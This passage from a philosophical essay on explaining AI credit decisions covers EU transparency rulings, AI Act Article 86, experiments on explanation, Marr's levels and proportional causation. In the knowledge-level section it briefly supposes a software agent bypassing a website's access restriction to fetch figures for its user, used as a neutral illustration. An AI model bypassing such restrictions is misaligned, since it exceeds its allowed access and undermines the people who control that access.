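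The press release and the judgment also differ over counterfactuals. According to the press release, "it could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In the judgment, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" this sufficiently transparent and intelligible. So a counterfactual may be enough in a case like CK's, but the judges didn't require one or promise that it would always be enough. The counterfactual would also have to be true of the model the company used, given the words "actually applied".

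A counterfactual would sometimes serve CK's purpose well. If she learned that she would have passed with a different address, she could object to the use of addresses. A counterfactual would help her less if she accepted that a factor was relevant but wanted to dispute its weight, because she would then need to know why the company chose that weight.

Dun & Bradstreet had also pleaded trade secrecy. The judges held that a company making this claim must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court thus becomes a second audience, which needs enough detail to check whether the explanation is true, while CK needs an explanation she can use. This answers part of the worry about Zhou and Danks's view of confidentiality.

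Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) reproduces the official text.

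The explanation must therefore cover the deployer's decision, and not only the model's output. A further paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, limits the article to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 will probably matter most where a person decides with a model's help.

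It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending regulation had postponed the requirements for Annex III systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to 2 December 2027. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from a privacy think tank, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX, which implies that it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so a bank might argue that nobody can invoke it before December 2027.

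### A false explanation that feels clear

An explanation can suit its audience and still be bad. The letter that blamed late payments for a refusal caused by a postcode was clear and easy to accept, but it gave the wrong reason. If suiting the audience were enough, a lender might do best by telling people whatever they find convincing.

Nyrup and Robinson consider an extreme version of this objection. A model predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives ask why. Suppose that the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, and that they believe in astrology. Information about the stars would then be a good explanation under the definition. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that coherence is hardly ever the only purpose. Relatives usually want a story that is also accurate, and astrology cannot help with that. Someone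 who did aim only at a coherent story could be criticised on ethical grounds for being paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson think this criticism is stronger than denying that astrology can ever explain anything, but they leave room for the view that accuracy should sometimes give way, for instance when a patient is dying.

Zhou and Danks distinguish descriptive from normative intelligibility. A system is descriptively intelligible to people who believe they understand it. It is normatively intelligible to people who have the understanding their goals require, whether or not they believe they have it. The postcode letter would do well on the descriptive measure because it feels clear to the applicant. It fails on the normative measure because her goal is to get a loan, and the letter leads her to expect one after clearing her late payments. Judging intelligibility by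 her needs therefore counts against the letter.

They argue, though, that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if it is simpler than the truth and its wrong implications concern only situations the person will never meet. Suppose the bank told the applicant that each late payment takes 10 points off her score, when it really takes off 8. If she cleared both late payments, she would expect to score 56 and actually score 52, so she would get the loan despite the error. But if she cleared only one and reduced her debt share to 35%, she would expect to score exactly 50, actually score 48, and be refused again. A bank seldom knows which of these its customers will try, so it has good reason to give the right number even under a theory that would sometimes excuse the wrong one.

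The objection is harder to answer when the explainer also chooses the purpose. A lender might want its letters to stop people from complaining, and a soothing falsehood would serve that aim. Neither theory rules out this aim. Nyrup and Robinson can reply that the aim is a bad one, which seems right, but that reply comes from ethics, not from their definition. Protection against such falsehoods has to come from whoever sets the purpose. In CK's case, the judges set it, and they chose a purpose that false information would defeat.

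### What the experiments measured

The distinction between needing and feeling also affects how researchers should test explanations. Asking people whether they found an explanation helpful measures only descriptive intelligibility. A better test is whether it helps them predict the model's outputs more accurately or catch more of its mistakes. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) reviews experiments of both kinds, in which the common post hoc methods do badly. People who saw feature attributions or counterfactuals made little or no better use of the model than people who did not. In studies that tested prediction, such as the one by van der Waa and colleagues, explanations did not improve people's predictions of outputs for new inputs.

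In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants first answered alone, then saw the answer of a model that was right 86% of the time and could change their minds, with extra pay for each correct answer. They got 53.9% right, against 55.5% for a control group that had no model. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, though they would have done far better by copying the model's.

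Telling people how accurate a model is does not solve this, although accuracy is an obvious thing to include in a function-based explanation. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who were told it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time.

Other explanations have done better. Buijsman cites studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which researchers designed explanations for a particular task to make the model's answers easier to check. Participants then followed wrong answers less often and performed better overall. In a 2024 study by Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and gave others explanations as well. The answer-only group relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying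 on it after its answers got worse.

Experience is not reliable protection either. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of a model. Recruiters whose model was 85% accurate did worse, spent less time and made fewer clicks than those whose model was 75% accurate. More experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, so they did better than their colleagues when using the weaker model and worse when using the stronger one.

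In a 2023 study of 758 business consultants, some used GPT-4, then a leading language model, for a problem on which it lacked important context. Their answers were 23% worse than those of consultants who worked without it. Brief training in how to use GPT-4 widened the gap, which was 29% for trained consultants and 16% for untrained ones.

These two experiments compared people with different tools or training, and did not vary the explanations. Buijsman reports no direct comparison of experts and laypeople who received the same explanations. The claim that the two groups need different explanations is plausible, but it rests mainly on an analysis of their goals rather than on experimental tests.

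A null result can also come from the task. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman presents a proposal, developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, for telling when it does. Researchers should first specify a decision, a score for each possible result and how people are expected to use the explanation. They should then calculate how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the information about each case, compared with always making the one choice that works best overall.

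Suppose 90 of every 100 loan applicants would repay. An officer who approves everyone is right 90% of the time. If an ideal reasoner with all the application data could be right 92% of the time, an explanation based on those data could improve on approving everyone by at most two percentage points. An experiment on this task would probably find no effect, however good the explanation was. Hullman adds that a feature attribution would not help an ideal reasoner who already had the data, because it contains no further information about whether the applicant will repay. It can still help ordinary people if it leads them to notice something in the data that they would have missed.

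Buijsman interprets the failures differently, arguing that the explanations did not give people understanding because those who saw them could not predict the model any better. On this view, the experiments provide little evidence about how understanding would affect people's decisions. This argument could protect explainability from all contrary evidence if every explanation that fails to help is dismissed as not a real one. The claim remains testable as long as researchers measure prediction separately from decisions. They could then check whether people who become better at predicting a model also become better at deciding when to follow it.

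### Whether users need explanations of outputs at all

A loan officer might reasonably doubt that explanations matter if the model is accurate, and several philosophers have argued that they don't. Alex John London points out that doctors have often used treatments that worked without knowing why, and that a less accurate but more explainable model would harm patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system if a reliable process produces its results. Maya Krishnan adds that developers can detect and reduce discrimination by examining a model's outputs, without explaining them. Buijsman suggests that all three arguments assume a procedure is acceptable if it leads to the right results often enough.

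Buijsman accepts this assumption for the sake of argument and tries to show that even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want explanations. In high-stakes settings, a person usually stands between the model's output and the final decision. The model's accuracy improves the decision only if that person follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. The experiments show that people are bad at this. Good explanations would make outputs easier to check. They would also help decision subjects contest mistakes and help developers correct them.

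The step about good explanations is the weakest. It rests on a few experiments with specially designed explanations, and on the observation that people explain important decisions to each other and presumably would not do so if it did not help. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better final decisions, the argument gives no reason to reject it. The argument does show that a model's accuracy on test data is not enough to decide whether to use it, as the hotel reviews illustrate.

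Other reasons for explanation do not depend on results. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to plan around the rules that govern them and to hold others to account for mistakes. An applicant could use general information about a system's aims, error rates and biases to object to the bank's use of it, but not to find out what had gone wrong in her own case.

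On Buijsman's account, institutions can still use opaque models, but they must be able to explain the final decision. They can do this by having people make and explain the decisions that others may want to contest. For example, one system for sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of a diagnosis, so the clinician can use the test results to explain the diagnosis. In another arrangement, a health insurer's model approves the claims it scores highly, and an employee examines the rest without the model's help, so the employee can explain every rejection to the claimant.

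A bank could copy the insurer by letting the network approve high scorers and having an officer assess everyone else without seeing the score. The officer could then explain a refusal without mentioning the network. This would make the refusal easier to contest, because the applicant could dispute the officer's actual reasons for it.

The officer's review would not remove the network from the explanation altogether. If the network had given the applicant a higher score, the bank would have lent to her without asking the officer, so by Woodward's test her score made a difference to the refusal. Her colleague might have got a loan because of a high score from the network, despite circumstances that the officer would have rejected. If she asks why the bank refused her and not her colleague, the officer can explain only what happened after her application reached the desk. The bank would still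 have to explain the network's output.

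## Levels at which a model can be described

The bank could explain the network's output by listing which scores the network gives for which inputs, without looking inside it. An engineer could describe the steps that lead from the inputs to the score, or the weights and chips that carry out those steps. These all describe the same network at different levels.

### What a level is

List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories that people use to describe or explain the world. Each level captures some distinctions and omits others. An applicant with 36 points and one with 44 look different if the bank records scores, but the same if it records only acceptances and refusals.

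The level of description therefore affects what counts as a difference-maker. Clearing one late payment would change the applicant's score but not the decision to refuse her.

One way levels can relate is by **supervenience**. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. The network's scores supervene on its weights, its inputs and the workings of the computer that runs it. If two copies of the network give the same applicant different scores, at least one of these must differ between them.

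The reverse does not hold, because different lower-level facts can produce the same higher-level fact. Philosophers call this **multiple realisation**. For example, if an engineer swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, the weights file changes but every score stays the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. List points out that supervenience and multiple realisation often occur together, but that supervenience can also occur without multiple realisation.

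### Marr's three levels

The best-known set of levels comes from research on vision. In *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that understanding an information-processing machine completely requires understanding it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

A description at the **computational level** covers what a machine computes and why but, despite the name, leaves out the steps of the computation. A cash register, for example, adds because addition fits what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper pays for them all at once or in two piles. Marr notes that these conditions define addition, so multiplying the prices would be wrong.

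A description at the **algorithmic level** covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. A cash register might use decimal digits, add them from right to left and carry whenever a sum exceeds 9. The choice of representation affects which procedures are practical. For example, multiplication is harder with Roman numerals than with decimal digits.

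A description at the **implementation level** covers the physical parts. A cash register uses wires and transistors, but a child adding on paper may follow the same procedure.

Marr thought that the levels were only loosely connected, so some phenomena need an explanation at only one or two of them. The afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb is mainly due to the physical mechanisms of the eye. Part of the explanation for the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, must be a network in the brain with two stable states, but few people would accept an account that didn't also mention that the drawing fits two different cubes. Similarly, a faulty memory chip could explain why the bank's computer turned a 52 into a 36, but the chips would not usually help to explain a model's refusal.

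### Two procedures for one function

Knowing what a machine computes does not tell us how it computes it. Zhou and Danks illustrate this with two programs for x² − y². For x = 5 and y = 3, the first calculates 5² − 3² = 25 − 9 and the second calculates (5 − 3)(5 + 3) = 2 × 8, and both return 16. The results always agree because (x − y)(x + y) = x² − y². The programs therefore have the same description at the computational level, but their descriptions differ at the algorithmic level because only the first squares x and y.

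If both programs calculated exactly, they would give the same output for every input. But real machines round, so their outputs can differ. Suppose each program keeps only three significant figures, and x = 101 and y = 100, for which the correct answer is 201. The first program squares x to get 10,201, rounds this to 10,200, subtracts 10,000 and returns 200. The second multiplies x − y, which is 1, by x + y, which is 201, and returns 201.

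Marr made the same point about vision, where different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when researchers push them to their limits. Marr and Tomaso Poggio concluded, largely from experiments on human perception, that the brain does not use their first algorithm for combining the images from two eyes. They kept their theory of what the brain computes and changed only the algorithm.

Researchers can also look for the procedure inside a network. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that read arithmetic expressions from left to right. To evaluate 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), a network might work out each bracket once it closes: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it might keep a running total and flip the signs where necessary: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. After reading the 3, the network should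 represent −1 under the first strategy and 6 under the second. Hupkes and colleagues trained other networks to read such values from the original network's internal activity, and the results fitted the running total better. Zednik notes that this method does not let researchers intervene on the network, which limits how much it can explain.

### Who asks about which level

Zednik uses Marr's levels to work out what different people need to know about a system that estimates loan risk. Zednik splits the computational level into a what-question, about what output the system gives for each input, and a why-question, about the regularity in the world that those outputs follow.

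When a bank uses an AI system to assess loan risk, the teller has to know what to enter, including the format of the date of birth, and where to find the output. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A regulator may want to know whether the system associates a foreign place of birth with risk. Zednik argues that the employee and the regulator should look at what the system represents in the world rather than at its internal workings. Engineers have to examine those workings because they may need to change them.

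The table applies these questions to the credit network. The algorithmic answer is only an illustration, since the network's actual procedure is unknown.

| Marr's level | Question | Answer for the credit network | Who mainly asks, on Zednik's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it do? | It returns about 36 for an income of 2,000 euros, a debt share of 45% and two late payments. | Staff who enter the data |
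| Computational | Why does it do that? | Past borrowers with high debts and late payments defaulted more often. | Staff who decide on loans, regulators, applicants |
| Algorithmic | How does it do it? | It combines the inputs into a learned category, roughly "overstretched", which lowers the score. | Engineers |
| Implementation | Where does it happen? | In the memory and processors of the bank's computer. | Engineers, especially those who look after hardware |

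Zednik's view that applicants ask the why-question is doubtful. Zednik reasons that the GDPR may entitle them to know which factors contributed to a result, but not how the system calculated it. Yet the most useful thing to tell our applicant is that she would have scored 52 with no late payments, and by Zednik's definition this answers a what-question. The Court of Justice has since ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Elsewhere, Zednik does allow for exceptions, such as applicants who may ask a where-question because they want to know which country's laws protect their data.

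Why-questions are also harder to answer for a trained network than for a cash register, whose designers decided that it should add. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. Its developers knew what they had trained it to do, but they would have given the wrong answer if asked why it classified a tank as friendly or enemy.

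### Other accounts of levels

In *The Knowledge Level*, Allen Newell (1982) proposed a level of description above the symbols that programs manipulate. At this **knowledge level**, we describe an agent by its knowledge and goals, and predict its behaviour with a principle of rationality, which holds that an agent will do whatever it knows would achieve one of its goals.

The software agent's user wanted figures from a restricted website. If the agent's goal is to supply them and it knows a way around the restriction, the principle predicts that the agent will bypass the restriction. This prediction doesn't depend on how the model stores that knowledge. But if the agent also knows that it could get the figures by asking its user for an access token, the principle alone doesn't predict which it will do. Dennett's intentional stance yields much the same kind of prediction. Marr's computational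 level also leaves out the procedure, but describing a cash register at that level doesn't involve attributing a goal to it.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, define a level of abstraction more generally as a set of observables. An observable is a variable with a specified range of values and a statement of what it stands for. A driver can describe a traffic light with one observable that takes the values red, amber and green, while someone building the light would do better to measure wavelengths. A wine taster needs observables such as acidity and colour, while a buyer needs the price and the supplier.

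The choice of observables can make an orderly system look random. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a chess game from a position that shows only which column each piece is in. Whether a move captures a piece then seems random. If we recorded only late payments, the bank's decisions would likewise seem arbitrary, because the applicant and her colleague both have two late payments but only the colleague got a loan. Recording their debts as well removes the apparent randomness. List similarly argues that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

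List also argues that levels need not form a single ranking. Biology and geology may both be at a higher level than physics without either being higher than the other. Even when higher-level facts supervene on lower-level ones, there may be no way to translate higher-level statements into lower-level language. If there are infinitely many possible lower-level states, there are more sets of such states than there are sentences in any ordinary language. Most of these sets therefore have no sentence that describes them, and the set that corresponds to a given higher-level statement may be one of them.

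In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz modify and extend List's framework and identify two conditions under which supervenience does guarantee a translation. The more demanding condition requires that a single description can cover both levels and the relation between them. List replies that this comes close to assuming the laws that would link the levels.

The counting argument seems weaker for neural networks than for the physical world. A network in a digital computer has a finite number of possible weight settings and accepts inputs of limited size. In principle, one could translate any statement about its scores by listing all the combinations of weights and inputs that make it true. The list would be far too long to use, and whether it would make the higher-level statement redundant is a further question.

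In all these accounts, a level is a way of describing a system, not a part of it, and a description can be correct while leaving out most of the detail. The accounts differ on how many levels there are. Newell and Marr each propose particular levels, whereas Floridi and Sanders allow a new one for every useful set of observables.

### Systems without a simple description

Some systems may have no simple description at the algorithmic level. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of theory. A problem has a **Type 1 theory** if one can say what has to be computed, and why, separately from any algorithm. For example, mathematicians can define the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, without mentioning an algorithm for calculating it.

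A problem has a **Type 2 theory** if many processes solve it by acting at the same time and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr's example was predicting how a protein folds. At any moment a few of the forces on the chain are decisive and the rest have little effect, but most may be crucial at some stage, so a theory that ignores some of them for simplicity will fail. Marr added that there is a spectrum between the two types.

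Marr drew the distinction to classify problems, but it is also useful for the procedures that networks learn. Programmers write ordinary software to fit a description that they already have. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) points out that evolution and development do not have to fit one, so there may be no abstract description that perfectly captures what a brain does. Training does not have to fit one either, because it rewards accurate outputs whether or not the steps that produce them are separable. The credit network might have no part that counts late payments. Thousands of weights might each change the score slightly, by amounts that depend on all the others, and the shortest accurate account of the procedure might then be the network itself.

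This is possible, but it does not follow from the size of a network. Marr warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there isn't one, and Hupkes and colleagues found evidence of a simple strategy in their network.

But one can also accept a simple theory too soon. Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of the images differ. The theory fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in those statistics and still look the same. Marr concluded that a theory can predict correctly very often even though the true explanation is quite different. The credit formula might be such a theory, since it predicts nearly all the network's scores but may not describe how the network arrives at them.

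### Whether Marr's levels suit language models

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that researchers can use Marr's levels to study language models much as cognitive scientists use them to study people. At the computational level, they start from the main training objective, predicting the next word or part of a word. McCoy and colleagues had predicted from this objective that models would do better when the correct answer is common text, even in tasks where that should be irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4 to count letters, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. It decoded simple ciphers correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

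GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are not a guide to what current models can do. They do show how a fact about training can explain an error without describing the network's internal workings. That fact explains why GPT-4 was more likely to miscount 29 letters than 30, though not which steps led to a particular wrong count. Next-word prediction is also only part of current models' training, which developers continue with other methods, such as human feedback.

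At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues infer models' procedures from patterns in their errors. Models that process images and text can easily find an object that differs from the others in a single feature. When the object differs only in its combination of features, they do worse as the number of objects grows. They also mix up features, such as reporting a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. People make similar mistakes when they have to take in several objects at once. Ku and colleagues conclude that the models probably process the objects in parallel, using shared representations of colour and shape.

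Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, though they concede that neural networks blur the line between this level and the algorithmic level. Zednik reserves the implementation level for hardware and discusses the parts of a network that detect particular features mainly under the algorithmic level.

An earlier version of Marr's scheme handles this better. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) described four levels, separating the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that realises them. Weights and circuits fit the mechanism level, because the same network can run on different chips. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), on assessing whether AI systems are conscious, also finds a single implementation level too crude and divides it into three.

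Researchers also disagree about how many levels an explanation has to cover. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls on interpretability researchers to use Marr's levels, and holds that understanding a neural system ultimately requires all three. Marr thought one or two levels were enough for some phenomena. Both claims can be true, because understanding a whole system is a larger task than explaining one of its outputs.

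*Cross Talk opposing view* (2024), one side of a debate in the *Journal of Physiology*, argues that Marr's levels are not a useful framework for neuroscience. They still seem useful for sorting questions about AI models, because sorting does not require sharp boundaries between levels. But they could mislead researchers who assume that every trained network has a neat algorithm to find.

### Whether levels belong to the system

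Floridi and Sanders think that levels belong to our descriptions, and they doubt that reality itself comes in layers. They object that Marr, Dennett and others assume without argument that their preferred levels of explanation match the way a system is organised. Floridi and Sanders still hold that some descriptions are better than others, and that we can compare levels by how well they fit together, how fully they use the available data and how well they serve explanation and prediction.

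List argues that levels are probably real. Scientists explain the world very successfully using different concepts for particles, cells and minds, and it would be a kind of miracle if nothing in reality corresponded to these levels. The philosopher John Heil, whom List quotes, objects to inferring features of the world from how we describe it. Marr's change from four levels to three gives some support to Heil, because his description changed while brains stayed the same.

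We can explain a model's output without settling this dispute. We can choose whether to describe a program for x² − y² by its results or by its steps. But once we ask about the steps, whether the program ever calculates 25 is a fact about it, and its rounding errors may reveal the answer. Likewise, whether any part of the credit network counts late payments is a fact about the network.

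## Whether a complete account of the computation is enough

An engineer could record every number the network used to score our applicant: the numbers that represent her, the weights, and the result of each multiplication and addition up to her score of 36. This record, called a full trace, would be as complete an account of the computation as anyone could give, but philosophers disagree about whether it would also completely explain the refusal.

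### The argument that nothing is missing

The weights, the input and the program together determine the output. Other things influenced it only through these. The training data affected the refusal by shaping the weights, and the applicant's spending affected it by changing the figures on her form. A full trace therefore includes every cause that operated while the network computed her score. If explaining an event means giving its causes, an account that omits none of them is a complete explanation, and a shorter account is only more convenient.

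Language models compute a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.9 and "approve" 0.1, and then picked "approve", the arithmetic would explain why that was unlikely but not why it happened. A trace that also includes the random number is enough to derive the output.

Most of this argument holds up. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, accepts that even the most opaque network is formally a "mathematical glass box", because it performs only definite calculations. The argument is weaker on how the network came to have its weights, because a trace begins with the finished weights. A regulator who wants to know why the network penalises late payments at all would have to look at the training data. But the two main objections are that nobody can follow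 a full trace and that it contains too much information.

### Why nobody can follow the trace

The first objection is that the full trace of a large network is not enough of an explanation for anyone. Its premises are that an explanation is enough for a person only if it lets them draw the inferences they need, and that nobody can draw those inferences from the full trace.

Zerilli supports the second premise by distinguishing three grades of access that people can have to a system's workings. A system is **tractable** if its operations are definite calculations, which is true of all technical systems. It is **intelligible** if an expert can inspect it part by part, and **fathomable** if a person can take in the whole of it at once. Zerilli borrows a test for fathomability from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A system passes if someone could work through every calculation behind a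 prediction in a reasonable time.

The credit formula passes, since it needs only three multiplications. A formula with 5,000 terms of the same sort would be intelligible but not fathomable, because an engineer could still look up what any one term does. Lucie's network is merely tractable. Zerilli grades other systems as follows:

| System | Tractable | Intelligible | Fathomable |
|---|---|---|---|
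| Simple linear regression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long rule lists, boosted decision trees, random forests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convolutional networks, support vector machines, humans | Yes | No | No |

Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, which means roughly that each input adds or subtracts its own amount regardless of the other inputs. The middle row does not quite fit this account, because random forests, which pool the answers of many decision trees, are not linear. But people can read a single tree, so intelligibility seems to depend on whether they can make sense of the parts.

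If Lucie spent ten seconds on each of her network's 150,000 or so connections, she could calculate her score of 550 by hand in about 52 eight-hour days. At the same rate, a single word from a language model with 100 billion weights would take her more than 30,000 years. Even after finishing the calculation for her own network, she would not know what the 13,483 in the middle had to do with her credit. Zerilli would say that she had a formal explanation but not a semantic one, which would tell her what the parts of the system do in producing its output.

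Erasmus and colleagues reject the first premise of this objection, so they could accept everything Zerilli says about access and still count the trace as an explanation.

### Why the trace contains too much

The second objection would apply even to someone who could follow every step. It goes back to an example the philosopher Hilary Putnam used in the 1970s. Sober (1999) gives measurements for it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The sizes, shapes and rigidity of the peg and board explain this.

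In principle, one might also deduce it from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam denied that this deduction would explain it. According to Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism*, Putnam held that an explanation must bring out the relevant features of a situation without burying them in irrelevant information.

Lugg replies that we could call the deduction an explanation, though not a revealing one. Sober likewise thinks that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. The peg's green color is irrelevant to why it went through the square hole, but its particles are relevant because they give it its size and rigidity. Details that bore one person may also be what another needs. Finding out which carcinogens cigarettes contain helps to explain why smokers get cancer, even if different cigarettes contain different ones.

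Putnam did not much mind whether people called the particle story a terrible explanation or no explanation. Stephen Yablo made a stronger claim in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. Sophie sees a crimson target and pecks at it. Saying that she pecked because it was crimson suggests that she would have ignored a scarlet one, which is false. Yablo therefore says that the redness is proportional to the pecking and the exact shade is not. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) reports that Yablo considers the claim about red at least preferable to the claim about crimson and, in this case, the only true one.

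If Yablo is right, someone who cites a full trace as the cause of a refusal is mistaken. Woodward (2021, Chapter 8) takes a milder view, treating proportionality as a reason to prefer one causal claim to another that other considerations can outweigh. He also discusses evidence that ordinary people's judgments follow proportionality.

### Two conditions for making a difference

In 2009, List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned Yablo's idea into a test. A factor makes a difference to an effect if it meets two conditions:

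- Presence: in every relevantly similar situation where the factor is present, the effect occurs.
- Absence: in every relevantly similar situation where the factor is absent, the effect does not occur.

They illustrate the test with a drug that cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. One patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because a patient who took 100 mg would not recover. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because a patient who took 200 mg would still recover. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

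The credit refusal works the same way. In the table, one of the applicant's figures changes at a time while the others, including her debt share of 45%, stay the same.

| Candidate | Presence: refused whenever it holds? | Absence: accepted whenever it does not? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two late payments | Yes, she scores 36 | No, with one she scores 44 |
| At least one late payment | Yes, she scores 44 or less | Yes, she scores 52 |
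| Income under 4,000 euros | No, at 3,500 euros she scores 51 | Yes, she scores 56 or more |
| Income under 3,400 euros | Yes, she scores less than 50 | Yes, she scores 50 or more |

The bank refused the applicant because she had at least one late payment, and it would have refused her whether she had one or two. The bank would mislead her by citing exactly two, because she might clear one of them and apply again.

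The full trace fails for the same reason as "exactly two". Whenever the network computes exactly these numbers, it refuses her. But if she had earned one euro more a month, many of the numbers would have changed slightly, and the network would still have refused her.

If the question were why she scored exactly 36, "exactly two late payments" would meet both conditions. The more precisely someone specifies the output, the more of the trace is relevant to explaining it. Most people who ask about a refusal do not care about the exact score.

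### Which alternatives count

The test also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar to the actual one. If we considered only what actually happened, the presence condition would be trivially met, because the applicant did have two late payments and the bank did refuse her. List and Menzies therefore include situations that differ slightly from the actual one. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that this introduces a choice that their theory does not explain.

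Jäger's other objection is more damaging. Suppose experimenters put one crimson disk and one blue disk in a box, and happen to draw the crimson one for Sophie. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue and she would not have pecked. So "crimson" meets both conditions, although the exact shade matters no more to her than before. The same problem could arise for the applicant. If both her late payments happened because her bank card stopped working for a week, then with a working card she would have had none. "Exactly two" would then meet both conditions, although one late payment would have been enough for a refusal.

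Jäger proposes that a cause must also be required for its effect. A cause is not required if it entails some less specific fact and the effect would still have occurred had that fact held without the cause. For example, having exactly two late payments entails having at least one. The bank would still have refused the applicant if she had had at least one but not exactly two, so having exactly two was not required. Jäger excludes artificial either-or facts from the test because they would disqualify good causes such as redness. The added requirement seems to be the right repair, and it counts even more clearly against citing the full trace.

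But the exact figure is misleading only if the bank gives it alone. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* considers a 32-pound picture that falls, when any picture over twenty pounds would have fallen. We can cite the exact weight as the cause as long as we also state how falling depends on weight. Likewise, the bank could give the applicant the exact figure without misleading them if it said, "You had two late payments, and with your income and debts we refuse anyone who has at least one."

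The full trace includes the weights, which determine how the refusal depends on late payments. Anyone who has them can run the network with no late payments, then with one, two and three, and see where the decision changes. So the trace contains the information needed to explain the refusal, but it is too specific as an answer.

### Control variables

The philosopher John Campbell has a related idea, the control variable. Changing a control variable systematically changes the outcome of interest, as turning a radio's volume knob changes its loudness. List quotes Campbell's view that psychological states, which supervene on physical states, are control variables for what people do. On this view, there are no such control variables at the physical level, because states such as the exact condition of the brain are too fine-grained.

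List and Menzies discuss an experiment that illustrates this. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for something. Their program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many patterns of individual firing produce the same average. If one pattern had not occurred, another with the same average would presumably have taken its place, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention, rather than the exact firing pattern, made the difference to which target it reached for.

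List asks the same question about AI systems. The control variables for what a system does might always be at the level of its algorithm, or might sometimes be at a higher level, where we describe its representations and goals. In the second case, List would say the system has causal control over its actions.

In the credit network, the number of late payments is a control variable for the score, because each additional one lowers the score by about eight points. A single weight is probably not a control variable, since the effect of changing it depends on all the other weights. But the third part of Campbell's view is harder to defend for networks than for brains, because engineers can change any part of a network and run it again. If some group of neurons counted late payments, changing its activity would change the score systematically, so there would be a control variable inside the network.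 This is a realistic possibility, given that researchers have recovered some procedures from networks.

### Whether the lower level does all the work

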